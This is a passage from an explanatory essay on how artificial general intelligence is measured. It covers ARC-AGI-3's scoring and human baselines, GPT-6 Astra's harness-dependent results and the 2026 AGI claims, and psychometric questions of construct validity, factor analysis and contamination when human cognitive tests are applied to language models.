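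A fair comparison would give adults the same problems, ask them to review their answers without saying which were wrong, and count how many wrong answers they corrected and how many right answers they made wrong. The break-even rule would apply to them too, so an adult who got 95 per cent of the problems right would have to be very reluctant to change answers to avoid lowering their score. On the BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected a quarter of its wrong answers and made 3.5 per cent of its right answers wrong. Without the same counts for adults, nobody can say whether it reviews its work better or worse than most people.

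## Learning new tasks, and which system is tested

Most of the tests described so far measure what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how efficiently a system acquires skills it doesn't yet have. He designed a series of benchmarks, ARC-AGI, to compare machines with people on this measure. Between March and September 2026, the best score on the newest benchmark rose from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent, and two prominent executives declared that AGI had arrived.

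### Two learners with the same score

Chollet's definition, much simplified, is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

"Difficulty" means how much a task differs from anything the learner has met before, so the learner gets little credit for a slight variation on an old task.

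Suppose two learners take up a card game and both end up winning 60 per cent of their games. The game is equally new to both, so we can ignore difficulty. The units in this table are invented.

| Learner | Skill reached | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 10 | 20 | 60 / 30 = 2 |
| A program | 60 | 10 | 590 | 60 / 600 = 0.1 |

Anna and the program would do equally well in a tournament, but Anna learns 20 times as efficiently. If somebody changed the rules, she would probably be winning again by the evening, while the program would need another long round of practice.

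This is why Chollet rejects checklists of skills. Developers can get a high score on any known skill by writing the knowledge into the program or training it on enough examples. A program that beats every human at Go may be better evidence of its designers' intelligence than of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues and DeepMind's researchers include memory or learning on their lists, but only as one or two items in ten, whereas Chollet equates intelligence with learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

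Gubrud's job-based definition doesn't directly require efficient learning. A hospital can use a system that reads X-rays well even if it needed ten million of them to learn. Inefficient learning would be a problem if a new disease appeared and only 40 X-rays of it existed, so how much efficiency matters depends on how much of human work involves new tasks.

Chollet's formula is also hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for measuring built-in knowledge and experience. A language model is trained on far more text than any person will ever read, while a person starts with built-in knowledge from evolution. If we put all of a model's training text in the denominator, its score would be close to zero however well it performed. ARC-AGI avoids this problem by comparing performance on tasks for which prior knowledge should help little.

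### What happened to the first two benchmarks

Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in a 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules rely only on "core knowledge", such as knowing that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle.

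Language models without reasoning training did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, and according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper they were still doing so in March 2026. Reasoning models have done much better, and by July one of them, Claude Opus 5, had scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

The foundation suspects that experience explains part of this success. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed that the model's reasoning used the right code for the puzzles' colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The system would then resemble the card-playing program more than Anna. The colour code is weak evidence that experience helped, since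 it shows that the model knew the format but not that its answers depended on having seen similar puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use some combination of five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

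They also tested for novelty by counting two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. The final collection has 135 games: 25 public, 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The foundation wants the games to test four components of what it calls agentic intelligence:

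- **Exploration:** acting in order to find things out, because the game reveals little to a player who does nothing.
- **Modelling:** working out the rules well enough to predict what an action will do.
- **Goal-setting:** deciding which future state to aim for without instructions.
- **Planning and execution:** finding a route to that state and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

Planning here is closer to ordinary life than it was in the block-stacking problems, which stated every rule in advance. Goal-setting is a limited requirement, because a designer chose each game's winning condition and the player has to guess it. This differs from the self-direction that Goertzel found missing in 2023. A single score covers all four components, so a low score doesn't show which of them failed.

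### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. Only actions that affect the game count, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the system took, the score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from distorting the result for a whole game. Each level's weight is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Here is an invented example with five levels:

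| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |

A system can complete four levels out of five and have a weighted average of 5.5 out of 15, or 37 per cent. A score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not the share of games or levels solved.

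To limit costs, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level that took so long would have earned at most 4 per cent. The effect on that level's score is small, but the system also loses the later levels, because levels have to be completed in order. A system that needed six times the human number of actions on the first of five levels and then matched people on the other four would score about 93 per cent if allowed to continue, but under this rule it scores zero.

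### Who sets the human baseline

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, without instructions or practice. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. When it says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve all of them. For some games, as many as eight of the ten testers may have failed.

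The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. If four out of ten people finish the last level, in 40, 50, 60 and 90 actions, the baseline is 60. The person who took 90 actions would score 44 per cent, and the six who didn't finish wouldn't affect the baseline. A representative group of people would therefore average well below 100 per cent, though the paper doesn't report their average.

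This makes the baseline more demanding than the median of DeepMind's proposed sample, which would include everyone who took the test. It is also less informative, because it gives a single reference point rather than a distribution. A system that scores 100 per cent has done about as well as the middle of the successful players, but we can't tell whether it beat 60 or 90 per cent of all players.

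### Scores since March 2026

These are the highest scores on the semi-private games at three points in 2026:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider-neutral harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that preserves reasoning | 99.9% |

Scores stayed low for a while after the release. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The jump in July probably looks more abrupt than the underlying change in ability because of how the score is calculated. If a system cuts its actions on a level from five times the human number to 1.8 times, its score on that level rises from 4 to 31 per cent, and it also gets to try the next level.

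Later results are harder to interpret. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, lists several other systems with scores near 100 per cent, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with software that uses their providers' own features. But the systems' developers measured these scores themselves, on the public games. The foundation had already shown that such scores mean little by releasing a program that gets 100 per cent on those games by replaying human moves.

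Banwait's own system, Sarbloh, officially scored 16.53 on hidden games from a Kaggle competition that gives entrants nine hours, one graphics processor and no internet. An earlier prize winner scored 1.21, so the benchmark is far from solved for small systems. In *AI #197*, thezvi names GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so the September scores may not describe the best system now available.

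### One model, two scores

Astra's two scores differ because the two harnesses carry over different information from one move to the next. The Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, but keeps only the notes the model wrote as a record of its thinking. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and it compacts the older part of a long conversation so that the model can continue to use it.

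OpenAI had complained about this in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the official tests, where its reasoning disappeared after every action, as The Decoder explains. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI said it was puzzled that a model which had solved a longstanding mathematics problem did so badly at simple games. Preserving the model's reasoning and compacting its history tripled its scores, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September it had decided to publish both kinds of result.

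ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each setting of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

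The two famous scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. At high effort, it scored 54.8 and 99.9 per cent. More reasoning usually helped a good deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Astra scored much higher with no reasoning and a preserved history than with maximum reasoning and only its notes. At the "none" setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably came mostly from keeping the history of the game.

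On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49 per cent fewer tokens, so its better score did not come from more computation. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to use time and tokens to reconstruct it. Both versions were still much more expensive than the human testers, who cost roughly $13 per game before bonuses. Averaged over 55 games, the adapter run at high effort cost about $340 per game and the Standard run at maximum effort about $475.

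With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep using more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Such systems are also the most likely to score lower if a tester stops them early, since they may be slow to understand a game and quick afterwards.

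This result covers only efficiency within the games, while Chollet's formula also counts what a learner already knows. Astra had been trained on far more text than any of the people at the test centre had read. It was also released more than five months after the benchmark, which gave OpenAI time to train it on similar games, and ARC Prize does not say whether it looked for signs of this. The differences between the public and private games offer some protection. Even so, the claim that Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" is established only for experience gained after a game starts.

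The games also do not require a player to retain anything afterwards, so Astra's score of 99.9 per cent does not rule out a zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

### The model or the whole system

Because Astra has two scores, it is hard to say whether "it" learns new games as well as a person. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, partly because a score for the model alone would not show how the product performs when people use it. They add that the human brain also consists of distinct, connected modules, and that nobody proposes testing a person with some of them disconnected.

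Their own calculator objection applies to Astra, whose score at maximum effort rose by more than half when the same model was run with different software around it. They don't resolve this, but their rule that people and the system must have the same tools reduces the problem.

The rule works well for calculators and search engines, but it is less clear how to apply it to the most elaborate test of Astra, which used a harness called PRO-LONG that let the model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The human players had no code interpreter or scratchpad. Giving them Python would satisfy the rule, but most of them couldn't have used it. The comparison would then be fair if it is meant to include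 skill with tools, but not if it is meant to isolate how quickly someone understands a new game.

The rule hardly helps with Astra's two main scores, because the adapter provides something people already have. A person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. To put her in Astra's position in the Standard harness, we would have to erase her thoughts after every move and let her read only her own notes. The adapter is much closer to the conditions of the human test, though not identical, because the model can write precise notes in both harnesses and the human players had nothing to write on.

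ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it allows models from different companies to be compared under one minimal interface. Its belief that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way is more doubtful. A human player who lost her thoughts every few seconds would be severely handicapped, and we would not conclude from a bad result that she lacked general intelligence. Coping with such a handicap is impressive, but it is an odd requirement for AGI if AGI is defined as learning as efficiently as a human does.

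Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different criticism, that the adapter is proprietary scaffolding that rival developers can't use. The features are OpenAI's, but ARC Prize describes the adapter as a way to test any model with its own provider's context management, and Banwait's table includes such a result for a Google model. The harness gives Astra an advantage over models whose providers have built nothing similar, so comparisons between companies need care, but this doesn't affect the comparison with people.

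### What a harness may contain

Chollet's formula suggests asking how much information about the task a harness contains, rather than whether each part belongs to the model, because anything a designer builds into a harness counts as built-in knowledge. Preserved reasoning and compaction contain no information about any game. They raise skill a great deal while adding almost nothing to the formula's denominator, so the resulting score can fairly count as the system's own.

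A harness full of advice about the games is different, because it contains some of its author's intelligence. For this reason, the foundation's original policy, set out in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, excluded harnesses made for the benchmark from the official scores. Its evidence came from harnesses built by researchers it had hired, who had three public games in mind. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of a fourth game, but on a fifth the model scored 0 with or without it. The foundation concluded that such engineering does not carry over to new games, although this harness did carry over to the fourth. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody can tell in advance where a harness will help.

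The paper also predicts that the most general ideas will move from outside software into the model's own service. Prompting a model to reason in steps began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built it into o1. After such a move, a rule that excludes harnesses will allow a technique it excluded a year earlier, even though the ability of the combined system has not changed.

How the harness presents a game can matter as much as what it remembers. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in four forms. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when the level was a table of 4,096 numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, in 12 when a description of the layout was added, and in 6 when it could also write search programs. The human baseline was about 10. Each figure comes from a single attempt at an easy level, so the exact numbers mean little. People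 also saw a picture, and they would surely have struggled with the table.

Banwait concludes that the models' problem is perception, not planning. The foundation had reached nearly the opposite view of perception, because a good harness could make a model succeed with the existing input format. Banwait's strongest evidence seems to be the result on a harder level, where the model used up its actions when it saw only screenshots but needed only 6 actions when it also received a briefing. However, the briefing explained what the objects did and how the game worked, which the model would otherwise have had to learn through exploration and modelling. The briefing therefore removed most of the test along with the perceptual difficulty. Sarbloh's large lead over the earlier prize winner doesn't isolate the effect of perception either, because the two systems used different language models.

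### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Information Age reported that at the launch briefing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might one day decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. He cited Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to The Next Web (2026), he was replying to the man whose company built the data centre.

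Huang's commercial interest doesn't make the claim false. The larger problem is that neither he nor Brockman defined AGI, so nobody could check the claim. Huang had also said in March that "AGI has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 that month was 0.5 per cent. If he was right in March, Astra's results in September can't mark the point at which AGI was achieved.

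Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less definite than Brockman. Shortly before Brockman's remarks, he had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also suggested that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but declined to call it AGI. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and goals and always respond to the same action in the same way, whereas the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize therefore treats success on the benchmark as necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

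This position is consistent, but it means that the ARC series can only show that a system is not AGI. The foundation says that the gap it measures keeps changing and that it makes a new benchmark when systems catch up with the old one. The subjects it is considering for the next one include open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own successors. Few people do anything comparable to either. Such a benchmark would be useful, but a system could fail it and still learn every skill that an ordinary person can, so the benchmark would fit the foundation's definition of AGI less well than the games do.

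Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, objected to Brockman's claim because ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such example would refute a claim that Astra matches people at everything, but it might not disqualify Astra under "Levels of AGI", which requires ability at most cognitive tasks rather than all of them. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said she didn't believe Astra was AGI because there was no stable definition or measure to judge it by. If she is right, neither OpenAI nor the sceptics can show whether Astra qualifies.

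### Astra and the older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the premise that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The tests it covers include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, DeepMind's levels, and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars.

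The comparison shows that much of the case for Astra rests on a limited set of measurements. Astra has results in reasoning, software, computer use, science and professional work, but the society notes that it has not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain, the table lists only "prior GPT evidence". Results from earlier models may well carry over to a more capable one, but that is still an inference. Newer models don't always do better; Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored below Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3.

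Some of the direct results are also hard to interpret as evidence about AGI. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Judging Astra by the work-based definition in OpenAI's charter would require knowing how people score on the same tasks, since a person's score on AutomationBench, for example, could be well above Astra's or below it.

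The society included a set of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, because Marcus had referred to them in his reply to Huang. The tasks are very different, and Marcus and Brundage specified that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. This is a sensible form for a test because it doesn't let one failure decide the matter, as the negative argument does, and because it is meant to provide evidence rather than a definition. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus holds that Astra still falls short of conventional definitions of AGI and that good benchmark results don't show general ability.

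Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence, and that Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, switched to a different standard when he answered Huang. A system can fail two tasks and still pass, so a capable person could pass even if two of the tasks were beyond ordinary people. If three or more are, most people would fail the test, and a system's failure would not show that it is less general than they are.

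The AGI Society also points out that impressive results from several systems don't show that any one system can achieve them all, as the positive argument for AGI requires. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but producing it wasn't Astra's achievement.

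This rule is harder to apply to whole systems because, as Burnell and colleagues note, a system may call on other AI systems. A company could put a mathematics model, a driving model and a chatbot behind one interface and submit the result as a single system. Its generality would depend on how it handles a request that none of the parts was made for. If it can choose and combine its parts to handle the request, it has an ability that the separate models lacked, but if an engineer has to decide which model to use, the generality comes from that person's choice.

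## Whether human tests measure the same abilities in models

Hendrycks and colleagues put models through "the gauntlet of cognitive batteries used to test people". A model's scores can be interpreted like a person's only if these tests measure the same abilities in both. For example, a psychologist learns something about a person's memory when that person hears nine digits and repeats them correctly, but learns much less when a language model repeats them, because the digits are still in the model's context window when it answers.

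### What a score is evidence of

Psychologists cannot measure working memory or mathematical ability directly, so they estimate them from test results. They call a quantity estimated this way a construct. The results also depend on other things, such as how tired the person is and how clear the questions are. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its results reflect the construct.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies two long-established checks to AI benchmarks. The first, convergent validity, requires tests of the same ability to agree. A model that does better than most on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, should also do better than most on FrontierMath, a much harder set. The second, discriminant validity, requires these tests to agree more with each other than with tests of other abilities. If MATH scores predicted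 results on a geography quiz as well as they predicted results on FrontierMath, there would be evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, but not of a separate mathematical ability.

Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

$$P(x \mid f, \text{person}) = P(x \mid f, \text{model})$$

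Suppose an employer gives a test of arithmetic word problems, written in English, to local accountants and to accountants who have just arrived from Portugal. The test measures arithmetic among the locals, but mostly measures English among the newcomers. It can rank the locals correctly and still give a false comparison between the groups.

### Digit span

The digit span test, which involves repeating digits forwards, backwards and in numerical order, is part of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which ranks people against others of the same age. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave parts of this scale to ten models. Nine reached the 99.9th percentile on digit span.

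In people, digit span is evidence of working memory because those who can repeat long strings of digits also tend to do well at other tasks that require holding things in mind, such as mental arithmetic. This inference assumes that people can't look back at the digits after the tester reads them out. A model that receives the digits as text is more like a person reading them off a card, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the full context gave the models an advantage on some tests. The forward test also stops at nine digits, which 17.5 per cent of people in their late twenties can repeat, so it can't distinguish a model that fails at ten from one that could copy ten thousand.

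The tenth model, the small Gemini Nano, shows how badly an inference that works for people can fail for a model. It scored at the 99.6th percentile for repeating digits forwards but at the 2nd for repeating them backwards, and it got nothing right when asked to sort mixed letters and numbers. It could repeat nine digits but reverse only three, a gap found in about 1 per cent of people. So the backward test seems to measure something in models beyond copying, even though they can still see the digits when they answer.

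This supports the treatment of working memory in DeepMind's ten-faculty framework. Burnell and colleagues define it there as manipulating information in service of a goal, so repeating digits would not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues test both recall and manipulation, and gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for working memory with text.

The models' Wechsler scores also did not follow the usual human correlations between abilities. All six models that could take images scored at or above the 99.5th percentile for working memory, but five of them scored below the 1st percentile for reasoning about pictures. Only about one person in a thousand has a gap that large. In 2024, using human norms to predict visual reasoning from memory scores would have given badly wrong results for five of the six models. Later models are better with images.

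### How factor analysis finds abilities

CHC theory, the source of Hendrycks and colleagues' list, rests mainly on factor analysis, which works roughly like this:

1. Give many tests to many people.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
3. Look for a small number of hidden factors that would produce roughly those correlations.
4. Check which tests depend most on each factor, and name the factor after what they have in common.

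The basic equation for one person is

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is the list of test scores, $f$ is the person's level on each factor and $e$ is error. The numbers in $L$, called loadings, show how strongly each test depends on each factor. If two mathematics tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, and nothing else connects them, their correlation will be 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

An exploratory analysis estimates all the loadings from the data, whereas a confirmatory analysis checks whether the data fit a prediction, made in advance, about which tests depend on which factors.

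Factor analysis can find only abilities on which the test-takers differ. Running requires legs, but an analysis of race results would not find a factor for having legs, because all the runners have two. CHC theory could likewise omit an ability that nearly all adults share. For example, hardly any adult would keep moving a disk back and forth without noticing, as some models did in the Tower of Hanoi experiments, so a test of noticing such repetition would not distinguish between adults. A list of abilities derived from differences between people may therefore miss some of the most basic abilities a model lacks.

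The same limitation applies to studies of models. If every model in a sample forgets everything between sessions, no factor for long-term memory will appear, however important that ability is.

### Factors across models

Ryan Burnell, the lead author of DeepMind's framework, had looked for factors in models' own results three years before DeepMind published it. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran an exploratory analysis and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82 per cent of the variation in scores. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave similar factors.

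They warned that the sample was small and that naming factors is partly subjective. The factor model also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index for which Kearns gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. In the published scores, two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores, so the factor may mostly reflect whatever OpenAI did differently with one line of models.

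Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested CHC theory more directly. For the version published in 2024, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They predicted that 12 tests would divide into four CHC abilities, with a general factor above them. The prediction failed because the analysis gave negative variances, which are impossible. They then found that a strong general factor and one smaller factor, which combined reading with specialist knowledge, fitted the data acceptably.

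| Sample | Tests | Average correlation between tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in typical studies | Various | 0.45 to 0.50 | A general factor explaining 40 to 50% of the variation, plus broad abilities |
| 29 models (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) | 27 | 0.56 | Comprehension, language modelling, reasoning |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) | 12 | 0.73 | A general factor explaining 66%, plus reading and knowledge |

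Ilić and Gignac's correlations show why the four abilities did not appear. Their three tests of "fluid reasoning", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlate at an average of 0.55 with one another but 0.71 with the three reading tests. In one of the reasoning tests, HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with a reading test but only 0.45 with a test of elementary mathematics that was also supposed to measure fluid reasoning. Burnell and his co-authors had classified HellaSwag as a test of knowledge in 2023, and such disagreement among experts makes a test's label weak evidence of what it measures.

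The strong general factor could also partly reflect differences in model size or training that raise many scores at once. If a researcher tested children aged 3 to 18, nearly all the scores would rise together, because older children do better at almost everything. The main factor would largely reflect age, and even height would correlate with it. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor in models and their number of weights. This accounts for less than a third of the variation in the factor, so the number of weights can't be the whole explanation. The amount and quality of training data also differ between models, and could contribute.

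Kearns adds that models are an odd population to sample from because companies may release only those that did well in their own tests, and because the population changes much faster than the human one. Many public models are also modified copies of the same few originals, so a sample of hundreds of models can contain far fewer independent cases than a sample of as many people.

To separate size from ability, Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. On data from the same leaderboard, it fitted better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for its simplicity. The dominant factor, which seemed to represent size, disappeared. The estimated abilities also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the main alternative method, which ignores measurement error. Successful prediction is better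 evidence of an ability than the label given to a factor, because the prediction could have failed.

In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai used the general factor to propose another definition of AGI, in which the term refers to the pattern of positive correlations between test scores and not to a level of performance. By that definition, a group of very weak models could show AGI if those that did better on one test also did better on others. Nobody could use the definition to decide whether GPT-5 alone is AGI, because a correlation describes a group. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general ability", partly because their tests did not cover spatial ability and partly because the models might have learned expertise without being intelligent.

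### The dispute over CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence" and cite Canivez and Youngstrom (2019), among others, on its strengths and limitations. One issue is how far the broad abilities deserve separate scores. If the general factor explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's results, the broad abilities, narrow abilities and measurement error together account for the rest.

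Psychologists also disagree about what the general factor is. It may be a single resource, such as efficient processing, that helps with every task. Or, as Burnell and his co-authors suggested in 2023, test scores may be correlated because complex tasks tend to need several abilities at once. For instance, reading a word problem and following a map might both require attention, so people with good attention would do better at both. Test scores would then produce a general factor even though people had no single general ability.

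Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities can be useful for finding gaps in a model even if critics are right about its structure in people. A model can do well at one ability and completely lack another, even when the two are hard to separate in people, as GPT-5 does with mathematics and memory storage.

### Passing without the ability

A model can pass a test because it has already seen the answers, which is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of the problems in a test and has memorised the answers to a random 30 per cent. It will score 30 per cent from memory and another 42 per cent by solving 60 per cent of the remaining problems, for a total of 72 per cent.

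A model can't have memorized the answers to a digit span test, since a tester can invent new digits every time, but it can answer correctly by copying, without the ability the test is supposed to measure. The Wechsler test of general information asks questions such as who the first American president was, and every model reached at least the 99.6th percentile. Gemini Nano was at the 99.9th percentile on that test, but at the 2nd for defining words and the 0.1st for explaining how two things are alike. In people, broad factual knowledge usually goes with a good vocabulary, because both come from years of reading and conversation. A model trained on text that constantly repeats such facts can evidently have the knowledge without the vocabulary.

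Kearns argues that combining many tests should reduce the effect of faults in each. This works when the faults are unrelated, such as a wrong answer key in one test and a confusing question in another, but not when they all bias scores in the same direction. If some developers train their models on material that resembles every public mathematics test, those models will do better on all of them. Scores on the tests will then correlate, which will look like convergent validity but will be partly due to contamination.

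Rewording the questions can help detect memorised answers. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted models' scores considerably. A drop may mean the original score was too high because the model had memorised the problems, or the new score is too low because the wording confused it. Giving both versions to people would show whether the new version is harder.

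### Failing with the ability

A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues kept some of the Wechsler test's spoken instructions, such as "Listen", and some models replied that they were text-based assistants and could not hear the numbers. Others replied only "Okay, I'm listening!" Giving these replies no credit would count a misunderstanding of the format as poor memory.

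Galatzer-Levy and colleagues handled two other mismatches better. They left out a test that involves arranging physical blocks, and all the tests of processing speed, because they saw no way to give them fairly. As a result, they couldn't calculate an IQ for any model, but a missing score is more informative than a zero that only reflects a model's inability to move blocks.

GPT-4's reading results are harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no credit for recognising letters and decoding words, but two points out of three for reading comprehension and full marks for writing. GPT-4 could read a paragraph without recognising letters, which a child couldn't do, because it receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters, and never has to put a word together from its spelling. A user who asked which letters a word contained might well have got a wrong answer, but this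 weakness was not the evidence of poor reading that it would have been in a child.

Anthropocentric bias, which treats the human way of doing something as the only genuine way, can lead to two mistakes. One is to conclude from the letter test that GPT-4 couldn't really read. The other is to deny that a model has an ability when it succeeds by an unfamiliar method. Hendrycks and colleagues risk the second mistake when they prefer narrow tests because a system might solve broader tasks through "compensatory strategies". Narrow tests can help locate a weakness, but models pass even a test as narrow as digit span by copying.

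### Text without sight

In DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues list text perception as a separate ability, although it has no direct human equivalent. They describe it as easier than reading in one sense, since the model doesn't have to pick out letters and words from an image. They also note that the process loses information, which shows in models' trouble with spelling and their sensitivity to small changes in the text.

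They admit that it is unclear how such an ability should count towards AGI. Their rule is to compare how well a model and a person understand the same text. This is fair because both can read the text, although they take it in differently. A test of recognising printed letters would be unfair unless the model also received the page as an image, in which case the test would measure vision.

The framework gives two examples of abilities that some AI systems have and people don't: perception by lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and producing images directly. Human tests can't reveal such abilities because they are designed to measure abilities that people have. A human-based profile is therefore a poor description of what such a system can do, though this doesn't affect a claim that the system falls short of people.

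### Whether to keep the human tests

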